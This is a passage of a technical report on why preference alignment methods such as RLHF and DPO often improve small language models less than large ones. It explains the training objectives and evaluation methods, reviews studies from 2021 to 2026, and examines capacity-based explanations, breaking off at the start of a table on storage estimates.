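# Why preference alignment often helps small language models less than large ones

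## Preference alignment and how its gains are measured

Preference alignment is a late stage of language model training. People or AI systems compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all went through some version of this stage.

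How much preference alignment helps seems to depend on model size. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) reported that DPO clearly improved a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but barely improved one with 500 million. They tentatively attributed this to the limited capacity of small models. That may be right, but "capacity" can mean several things, and small models tend to differ from large ones in more than their number of parameters. In this report, "small" means up to about 3 billion parameters, though Gao and colleagues also count a 7-billion-parameter model as small.

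The reason preference alignment often helps small models less matters to anyone who wants to run a model on a phone or a private machine. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can now hold models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters, and only after compression to 4 bits per parameter. Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how app developers can build on it directly. If preference alignment does little at this size, the makers of such models need a different method, unless the cause is only that they copied their settings from larger models, which would be much easier to fix.

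Researchers also use small models as stand-ins for large ones, which works only to the extent that the two behave alike. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) ran its initial tests of several alignment methods on models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses weightings of benchmark questions learned on smaller models to predict the preference rankings of much larger ones.

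### From base model to aligned model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network with random parameters processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. This gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. The resulting base model is optimised to continue text like its training data (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions.

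Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the range of responses a model is likely to give. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability, weighting every token equally. The data contains only examples to imitate, with no comparisons showing that one plausible response is worse than another.

Preference alignment supplies that information through preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It usually starts from the SFT checkpoint, which is the model as saved at the end of SFT. Wang and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a separate method because its signal comes from an automatic check rather than from preferences, such as whether an answer matches the expected one or code passes its tests.

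### The RLHF objective

In RLHF, developers first use the pairs to train a reward model that scores chosen responses above rejected ones. This model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers usually follow Bradley and Terry in assuming that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the difference is $d$, the probability is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%.

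The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set, and $y$ is the model's response to it. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to $y$ given $x$. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, assigns the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before this training, normally the SFT checkpoint.

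The second term penalizes drift from the reference model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses that the current model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Beta ($\beta$) sets the weight of the penalty. If the model has become 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, the logarithm of that ratio is 2. With a beta of 0.1, the response carries a penalty of 0.2 units of reward, so the drift is worthwhile only if the response scores at least that much higher. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the model being trained can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

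This process takes a lot of memory and computation. In the standard version, developers keep four models in memory (the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a "value" model that predicts future reward) and generate new text at every training step.

### The DPO loss, with an example

DPO aims at the same objective without the reward model and without the reinforcement learning. The derivation rests on a known result. For any reward function $r$, the model that maximises the objective above is the reference model, reweighted:

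$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the model, $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry probability needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the pairs and two models. Its building block is the log-ratio of a response, which compares the model with its own starting point:

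$$u(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With that shorthand, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,u(y_w)-\beta\,u(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ (for "win") is the chosen response and $y_l$ (for "lose") is the rejected one. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is now over the preference pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before.

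Take a single pair, with beta at 0.1. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the modelled preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one a log-ratio of −1. In other words, the model is now 7.4 times as likely as before to write the first and about 0.37 times as likely to write the second. Then

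- the margin is $0.1\times 2-0.1\times(-1)=0.3$;
- the modelled preference for the chosen response is $\sigma(0.3)=0.57$;
- the loss is $-\log 0.57=0.55$.

So a fairly large shift in probability has moved the modelled preference only from 50% to 57%. To reach 90% at this beta, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22. With beta at 0.5, a difference of 4.4 would be enough. A low beta therefore permits more drift, because the model has to move further from its reference before the loss flattens out.

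Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss of 0.55 as +2 and −1, although in the first case the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training.

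RLHF trains on responses that the model itself has just written, known as on-policy data, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues sample that dataset's responses from the SFT model in their basic recipe, but they expect people to prefer reusing public datasets, where other models may have written both responses in a pair.

### Judged benchmarks and Elo ratings

Most studies use a judge to assess whether responses have improved, because a falling loss does not prove that they have. The judge is now usually another language model, since human votes are slow and expensive to collect.

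*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10, and the score is the average of the 160 marks. A change of 0.02 in the score is therefore a change of about three points in the sum of those marks. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, comparing answers in pairs, agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with humans ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and a model before and after preference alignment is often a close match.

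The other common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against an opponent. AlpacaEval computes the win rate over 805 fixed instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that is as good as the opponent gets 50%.

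The judge also favors long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the opponent model to be concise, its win rate against its usual answers fell to 22.9%, and when they told it to be detailed, the rate rose to 64.3%. They correct for this with a regression that splits each verdict into parts due to the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length part to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. The correction especially matters for preference alignment because the models that dropped most in the ranking were open-source ones trained with RLHF.

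Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many models on one scale. On the platform Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer; the paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) came with a dataset of 100,000 such votes. A statistical fit turns the votes into a rating for each model. The formula that leads back from ratings to votes, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

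$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the rewards stretched by a factor of $400/\log 10$, or about 174. The 57% from the DPO example would correspond to a lead of some 52 points.

Language models can replace the human voters here too. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) estimated Elo ratings for 20 models from a judge model's verdicts and compared them with ratings from human votes. The two sets of ratings differed by 54 points on average, enough to make one of two equally good models look as if it would win 58% of their matches.

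None of these scales is neutral between model sizes, because the choice of opponent and judge can increase or decrease the measured gain. In JudgeArena's version of AlpacaEval, for example, a model with 1.7 billion parameters wins 1% of its comparisons.

### Four meanings of "gain"

Studies that say small models benefit less from preference alignment do not all measure the same thing. At least four quantities are in circulation.

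- **Gain in judged quality.** This is the change in a judged score from a model's own SFT checkpoint to its preference-aligned version. It comes closest to the effect of the training stage, and "gain" without further comment means this.
- **Change on fixed benchmarks.** These are tests with set answers, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A fall caused by preference alignment is an alignment tax, and a rise is an alignment bonus. Usage varies, though, and Gao and colleagues also speak of a tax when an MT-Bench score falls.
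- **Final level.** This is simply how good the aligned model is. A small model will nearly always trail here, and most of the gap was there before alignment began.
- **Share of the distance closed.** This is the gain divided by the distance between the SFT checkpoint and some larger model.

These measures can easily give different results. In a hypothetical example, a small and a large model go through the same training. The target for both is a still larger model that scores 8.0 out of 10.

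| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Judged score after SFT | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Judged score after alignment (final level) | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Gain in judged quality | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Change on fixed benchmarks | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Share of the distance to 8.0 closed | 12% | 20% |

The small model's gain was 1.5 times the large model's. However, its final score was far lower, and it closed a smaller share of its remaining gap. Alignment also reduced the small model's performance on other tasks, while it improved the large model's. Depending on the measure, a paper could honestly report that alignment helped the small model more or less than the large one.

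Judged quality and fixed-benchmark scores can improve separately, so one can be a poor guide to the other. Zheng and colleagues showed this using SFT rather than preference alignment. When they fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. With a much larger set of conversations, MMLU reached 47.1, but MT-Bench was almost the same at 6.00.

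Gao and colleagues got mixed results when they applied DPO to the SFT checkpoint of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on one of their two datasets. Its MT-Bench score rose from 3.34 to 3.40, a total gain of only about ten points across 160 marks. The 8-billion-parameter teacher model scored 6.26, so DPO closed about 2% of the gap. The small model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 35.7% to 33.2% against an opponent of the same size, chosen to avoid disadvantaging small models. Its average over six fixed benchmarks rose from 42.0 to 42.7, but nearly all of that gain came from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

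A fair comparison of model sizes has to report each kind of measure separately and start each model from its own SFT checkpoint. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) comes close to this design. It covers five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starts every DPO run from the SFT checkpoint of the same size, and scores chat benchmarks separately from fixed ones.

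## Evidence that small models gain less

The idea that alignment helps small models less is older than DPO. The first evidence for it, from 2021 and 2022, concerned drops in scores on fixed benchmarks. Other researchers later compared judged quality, using different models.

### Benchmark losses, 2021–2022

An early experiment, reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), used a prompt instead of preference training. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers placed it before each test question to see whether a model would continue in the same manner. They tested seven Anthropic models, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. All seven shared one design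 and were pretrained on 400 billion tokens of the same data, so they differed in little but size.

The clearest size effect appeared in programming. HumanEval gives a model the first lines of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, then runs the model's code to see whether it works. On this test, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. A second coding test, QuixBugs, showed the same pattern. Askell and colleagues suspected that the prompt confused the smaller models.

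The pattern was less clear on other tests. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at all sizes with no clear trend, and formatting changes affected scores much more than the prompt did. The prompt also reduced toxic language. When the opening text was toxic, the reduction grew with model size, and the larger effect appeared only at about 12 billion parameters.

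Training was the obvious next step, because a prompt is a weak substitute for it. The ability to learn from 14 example conversations in a prompt improves with model size, so a small model might fail with the prompt and still learn the same behaviour from training.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and picked one of two responses at each turn, and these choices provided the preference pairs. To measure the effect of the training on general ability, Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, and TriviaQA.

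The smaller models lost accuracy after RLHF, an alignment tax that Bai and colleagues call "severe". The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed about level when it also contained a few solved examples. Both outperformed their base versions on every test except TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, RLHF helped the large models, and the effect increased with size.

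Bai and colleagues report a gain only for the two largest models, so RLHF seems to switch from lowering scores to raising them somewhere between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, a range in which they tested no models. On HumanEval, RLHF again lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones, but the range is wider because they left out the 3-billion-parameter code model, whose training was too unstable. The large models' gain on this test was modest, since a base code model with a suitable prompt did slightly better than the one with RLHF.

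This is still the most systematic evidence for an alignment tax on small models, but there are several reasons not to read a general threshold off it:

- The 2021 and 2022 results agree on where the sign changes, but they come from the same family of models, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.
- The multiple-choice questions listed the answer options in the prompt. Bai and colleagues found that this format helps large models and hurts small ones, which makes improvement with size look more sudden than it may be.
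- They compared the RLHF models with raw base models. But RLHF started from models that had already gone through "context distillation", a training step that teaches a model to behave as if the long prompt were present. The measured loss therefore includes the effect of both steps, and the prompt alone had already hurt small models at coding.
- Nearly all the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models. Responses from much smaller models look different, so the reward model was probably least reliable on the models that lost accuracy. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.
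- The penalty on drift was very weak. With a beta of 0.001, even a divergence of 100, more than their runs typically reached, costs only 0.1 units of reward.

Although RLHF lowered the small models' benchmark scores (the alignment tax), it seems to have improved their judged quality about as much as the large models' in the same experiment. In the crowdworkers' ratings, the Elo lines for the models before and after RLHF run roughly parallel across sizes. People who cite this work as evidence that alignment "does not work" on small models leave out these ratings.

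### Little gain over supervised fine-tuning, 2023–2024

*BabyStories* (2023) tested whether RLHF could improve the storytelling of two GPT-2 models, with 125 million and 774 million parameters, after pretraining on only 100 million words. RLHF had little effect on the smaller model or made it worse, while the larger one became noticeably better at writing stories.

Both of these models are small by current standards, and the larger one is well within the range of sizes that lost accuracy at Anthropic. The two results do not contradict each other, because storytelling and multiple-choice exams are different measures, but together they make it unlikely that a single parameter count separates models that benefit from models that don't. *BabyStories* is limited as evidence about model size because its models were trained on only 100 million words, while current small models are pretrained on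 trillions of tokens. Its models may therefore lack much more than parameters. Gao and colleagues nonetheless cite it to support their view that limited capacity makes small models overfit when they learn from human feedback.

A broader test came from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. The title refers to a new method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad and so needs no pairs. Before introducing it, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four existing methods on two families of models: Pythia, with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and the first generation of Llama, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The methods were

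- DPO;
- a simplified version of the reinforcement learning used in RLHF, which works on fixed data and replaces the reward model with a reward of +1 for each chosen response and −1 for each rejected one;
- SLiC, which pushes the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses apart until they reach a set margin;
- conditional SFT, which puts a tag for "good" or "bad" before each training response and then asks for "good" ones.

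All models trained on the same mixture of three public preference datasets, with the same settings except those specific to one method. GPT-4 then judged whether a model's response was better than the dataset response that SFT would have used as its target. People had written many of these targets, which made a 50% win rate hard to reach.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that up to 7 billion parameters, alignment brought "virtually no gains over SFT alone". They also report that only the 13-billion and 30-billion Llama models reached a win rate of 50%, and only with DPO or the simplified reinforcement learning. This second finding concerns win rates after alignment rather than how much alignment raised them, so it would favour large models even if alignment had helped every size equally.

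In the older literature, the first finding comes closest to showing directly that small models gain less in judged quality, and it comes from comparisons within model families. But Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that alignment would have added more if the base models had been better, or if the SFT data had been less like the preference data. Their SFT targets were a subset of the chosen responses, so before alignment began, the models had already learned to imitate many of the answers it was meant to favour, and mostly had left to learn what to avoid.

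The same paper provides some support for the first caveat. When Ethayarajh and colleagues applied DPO to Mistral-7B, a newer base model, using one of the three datasets, the model beat the SFT targets 60% of the time. Llama-7B had stayed below 50% on the full mixture, as had Pythia-12B, although it is almost as large as the Llama model that reached 50%. The 60% is not a clean comparison because the two experiments used different datasets. Still, the lack of gain up to 7 billion parameters seems to reflect the base models of 2023 more than the parameter count itself.

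The identical settings are also a problem, because a learning rate that suits one model size can be wrong for another. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves recommend smaller learning rates for smaller models.

### The 7-billion, 1.8-billion and 500-million comparison, 2025

The most direct recent evidence is the comparison by Gao and colleagues that opened this report. DPO changed the MT-Bench score by +0.34 for Mistral-7B, by +0.07 for Danube2-1.8B and by −0.02 for Danube3-500M. Each score is the average of 160 marks, so the total rose by about 54 points for Mistral-7B and about 11 for Danube2-1.8B, and fell by about 3 for Danube3-500M.

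The differences track model size, but the three models also differ in pretraining data and design. Mistral-7B comes from a different developer than the two Danube models, and those two belong to different generations. Gao and colleagues also report no repeated runs or error bars, so a fall of three marks is indistinguishable from no change, and it is hard to say how far the other two numbers would move if someone trained the models again.

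The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues report a "Student" row and an "SFT" row for each of the four models they treat as small. "Student" appears to be the model after ordinary instruction training and before it has seen any preference data. For the two Danube models, the published changes match the difference between DPO and "Student". The "SFT" score varies with the preference dataset, so that row is probably a rival method, further SFT on the chosen responses. The starting score of 3.34 given earlier for LLaMA-3.2-1B comes from the "SFT" row. Measured from "Student", the DPO gain on that dataset is 0.11 instead of 0.06, and the AlpacaEval win rate rises from 25.1% to 33.2% instead of falling from 35.7%. Mistral-7B, the teacher of the Danube models, has neither row, so its starting score is unknown.

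The table shows the changes from the "Student" row for the four small models, with the published change for Mistral-7B for comparison. DPO-MIX-7K is a curated mixture of preference pairs, and HelpSteer2 is a dataset of responses with helpfulness ratings. Changes in win rate are in percentage points.

| Model | MT-Bench at start | MT-Bench change, DPO-MIX-7K | MT-Bench change, HelpSteer2 | Win rate change, DPO-MIX-7K | Win rate change, HelpSteer2 |
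|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3.29 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +8.1 | +2.5 |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | +0.07 | +0.10 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.26 | +0.03 | +0.25 | +7.2 | +14.6 |
| Mistral-7B | – | +0.34 | – | – | – |

The 500-million-parameter model gained essentially nothing on either dataset, which fits the claim. The other results fit it much less consistently. On DPO-MIX-7K, LLaMA-2-7B gained less on MT-Bench than the 1-billion and 1.8-billion models did. It also gained 0.31 less than the same-sized Mistral-7B. That gap in gains is almost as large as the one between Mistral-7B and the 500-million model, which Gao and colleagues attribute to capacity. On HelpSteer2, however, LLaMA-2-7B gained the most on both measures. The win rates are not on a common scale, because each model was compared with a version of itself that Gao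 and colleagues had trained with their own method.

Using the "SFT" row as the baseline changes the results again. LLaMA-3.2-1B then gains only 0.06 from DPO on DPO-MIX-7K but 0.25 on HelpSteer2, where it goes from 3.13 to 3.38. The gains differ because the baselines differ, since the scores after DPO are nearly the same on both datasets (3.40 and 3.38). Measured from the "SFT" row, DPO lowered the score of LLaMA-2-7B by 0.41 on DPO-MIX-7K and raised that of the 500-million-parameter model by 0.23 on HelpSteer2, the opposite of the usual claim that small models gain less. One of the rows may also contain a copying error. On DPO-MIX-7K, the "Student" and "SFT" versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B have identical scores to two decimal places on all six fixed benchmarks, although their AlpacaEval win rates are more than ten points apart.

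Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to show that distillation from a larger aligned model works better than DPO for small models, which is a separate question from how the gain from DPO depends on model size. On the question of size, their study supports a fairly weak claim, that the smallest of their models gained nothing from DPO and one of the two largest gained a good deal.

### Small gains in single small models, 2025–2026

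In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) report that DPO did little for one small model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, for three epochs (passes through the data). Its AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 32.9% to 34.4%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 16.4% to 15.0%. The standard deviation of these rates was about 1.7 points, so neither change is distinguishable from zero.

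Yao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limited capacity of small models, but they did not train a larger model for comparison. They also started from the Instruct version, which, as its name indicates, had already been trained to follow instructions. That left DPO less to improve and made a small gain more likely.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The main task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The best SFT checkpoint was right 89.87% of the time, and applying DPO to it raised this to 90.05%, or about 73 more correct answers on the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and treat differences of this size as descriptive only.

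DPO can add very little to SFT on this task. The chosen response in each pair is the correct label and the rejected response is the wrong one, so the preference data contains nothing that the SFT data did not. Feng and Yang make much the same point to explain another of their results, that DPO without any SFT reached 89.46%. Since both methods train the model on nearly the same information here, there is no reason to expect a larger model to gain much from using both.

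Their second task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. In each preference pair, the chosen response was Shakespeare's own continuation and the rejected one came from the model. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three ways of building the pairs gave gains of 0.19, 0.28 and 0 over SFT scores of about 41 to 42. The model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 across random seeds, and the development set had only twelve sonnets.

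Feng and Yang conclude that preference tuning may become effective only once the model and the dataset are large enough. Their results are compatible with this, but their experiments barely test it, because they trained on 65 to 325 sonnet pairs and neither task measures what people prefer. For example, a continuation could be a better poem and still share fewer characters with Shakespeare's. Their DPO loss also omits the reference model, so their method differs from the one the other studies used.

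*MedLLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical question answering with a model of about 100 million parameters. DPO sharply increased the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers, but accuracy changed little. This can happen when the model already gives the correct answer a higher probability, because accuracy improves only when training moves a correct answer ahead of an incorrect one that had ranked above it. *MedLLM* takes the result as evidence that DPO at this scale refines distinctions the model can already make and does not add knowledge. That may well be true, but the same could happen in a model a hundred times larger, and *MedLLM* offers no comparison that would show whether size makes a difference.

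Studies that train several sizes of one model family are much more useful here, but there are few recent ones. In one, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, the small SmolLM2 test models could reach higher win rates after separate tuning, the opposite of the expected pattern.

### Smaller gains, benchmark losses and lower final levels

The evidence for **losses on benchmarks** comes mainly from Bai and colleagues, following earlier prompting results from Askell and colleagues. It covers a wide range of model sizes within one family, which makes it stronger than most later evidence. However, it describes 2022 models trained using RLHF with a weak drift penalty. Later DPO results do not show a comparable drop. The average benchmark score of LLaMA-3.2-1B rose slightly on both datasets that Gao and colleagues used.

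**Smaller gains** in response quality for small models appear in the comparisons by Ethayarajh and colleagues, in *BabyStories*, and in the headline numbers of Gao and colleagues, which compare unrelated models. The comparisons by Ethayarajh and colleagues are the most informative because they cover two model families and evaluate all the models in the same way. Studies of a single small model are weaker evidence. Yao and colleagues, Feng and Yang, and *MedLLM* all found small gains, but they can't show that small models gain less than large ones without comparing models of different sizes.

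Some results show only that smaller models end at a lower level. The smaller Llama and Pythia models, for example, did not reach a 50% win rate. Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with pairs of prompted models and choose the better answers. The Elo ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed up to 52 billion. The study left out models without a prompt because they would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation. The ratings therefore show that larger prompted models were better, but not how much the prompt had improved models of each size.

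## The view that small models have too few parameters

The most obvious explanation is that small models have too few parameters. Pretraining uses all of a model's parameters, so a small model has little spare capacity afterward. Preferences can depend on small details. One answer may be better only because it refuses a request that is harmful only in context, or because the other answer has an error in its third paragraph. A small model has fewer internal features to represent such differences, and each feature serves more purposes, so training the model to be more helpful may also change how it does arithmetic or recalls facts. A large model can learn the new behaviour without changing its other abilities. This would explain both the small gains in judged quality and the benchmark losses that Bai and colleagues found.

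The argument contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

- **Storage.** A small model cannot retain as much information as the preference data contains. It should then fail to fit its training pairs.
- **Representation.** A small model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, hardly differ between a good response and a slightly worse one. Training can then still shift the probabilities of particular texts, but little of what the model learns will carry over to new prompts.
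- **Interference.** A small model can store and represent what it needs, but any change to its parameters that produces the new behaviour disturbs old ones. It should then learn the preferences and get worse at something else.

Gao and colleagues mostly mean the representation claim, since they write of a limited capacity to capture "the complexities of diverse tasks and nuanced human feedback". They expect this limit to cause overfitting, which is hard to explain under the storage claim. A model that overfits has fitted its training pairs too closely, and it could not have done that if it had run out of storage.

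### FLAN and Flan-T5

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gave an influential early version of the capacity explanation. It concerned instruction tuning, a kind of SFT that uses no preference data. The researchers, at Google, wrote about ten instruction wordings for each of 62 existing datasets and fine-tuned a model, which they called FLAN, on the result. They then tested FLAN on types of task they had left out of training, to see whether it had learned to follow instructions in general.

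"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" compared models of five sizes after instruction tuning on about 40 tasks. The training left out question answering from memory, commonsense reasoning, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On these unseen tasks, instruction tuning substantially improved the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but made the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse.

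Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the 40 tasks might have filled the entire capacity of the smaller models, while the larger ones had some left over for following new instructions. They offered this only as a potential explanation and did not test it.

It is hard to believe that the small models lacked the storage for their training tasks. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples per dataset, so 40 tasks come to no more than 1.2 million examples. At 2 bits per parameter, one of the storage estimates discussed below, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 16 billion bits, or more than 13,000 for each example, and many of the answers were a single label. Even the smallest model would have had about 700 bits per example. Wei and colleagues also cite a counterexample, in which other researchers fine-tuned BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on instructions and found that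 it got better at unseen tasks when the prompt included a few solved examples. The small models may just have trained too long or at too high a learning rate, since Wei and colleagues describe a single recipe for all their models, with 30,000 training steps at one learning rate and results from the last checkpoint.

A year later Google released Flan-T5, a version of the existing T5 models trained on a much larger collection of tasks. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists 1,836 training tasks and five model sizes: 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks from 8 to 1,836 at each size. Accuracy on MMLU, which was not among the training tasks, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Only the 80-million-parameter model peaked before 1,836 tasks, while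 the others, including the 250-million-parameter model, were still improving at that point.

A Flan-T5 model with 250 million parameters benefited from instruction tuning on 1,836 tasks, which would be unlikely if 40 tasks had used up the capacity of a FLAN model with 8 billion. The two experiments differ in model design and pretraining, so Flan-T5 does not replicate FLAN, but it shows that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters can benefit from instruction tuning.

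The quality of the training data made a large difference at a fixed model size. When Longpre and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the 2021 FLAN collection, it scored 41.4% on MMLU without solved examples in the prompt. With the 2022 collection it scored 50.3%. The score fell to 41.7% when they removed the reversed tasks, in which the model is given an answer and must write the question. Someone who saw only the 2021 result might have concluded that a model of this size could do no better.

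One result in the same study does look like a capacity limit. Longpre and colleagues kept eight tasks in every training mixture and measured the models' performance on them. Performance peaked at about 200 tasks and then declined as the mixture grew. Larger models peaked later and declined less. So tasks do seem to compete with each other inside a model, and more so in a small one. This supports the interference claim, though the evidence again comes from instruction tuning.

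### Storage, counted in bits

For preference data, the storage claim can be checked with arithmetic. Each label records which of two responses is better, so it carries at most one bit, and the labels for 60,000 pairs carry at most 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes. The real figure is probably much lower because the labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. At that rate of agreement, a label carries about 0.05 bits of information about another person's choice, so all 60,000 labels would carry about 3,000 bits.

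A model can store far more than this. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, about 47 bits of information in total. Knowing how much information the biographies contained, they could calculate how much of it a model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1 bit.

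*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have memorised part of it. The paper estimated that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. These models had fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 500 million is an extrapolation.

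*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises these two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits, but the number depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained 0.78 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. When Allen-Zhu and Li compressed their models to 4 bits per parameter, as phone makers do, the knowledge stored fell to only 0.7 bits per parameter.

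| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Bits in a 500-million-parameter model | Multiple of 60,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
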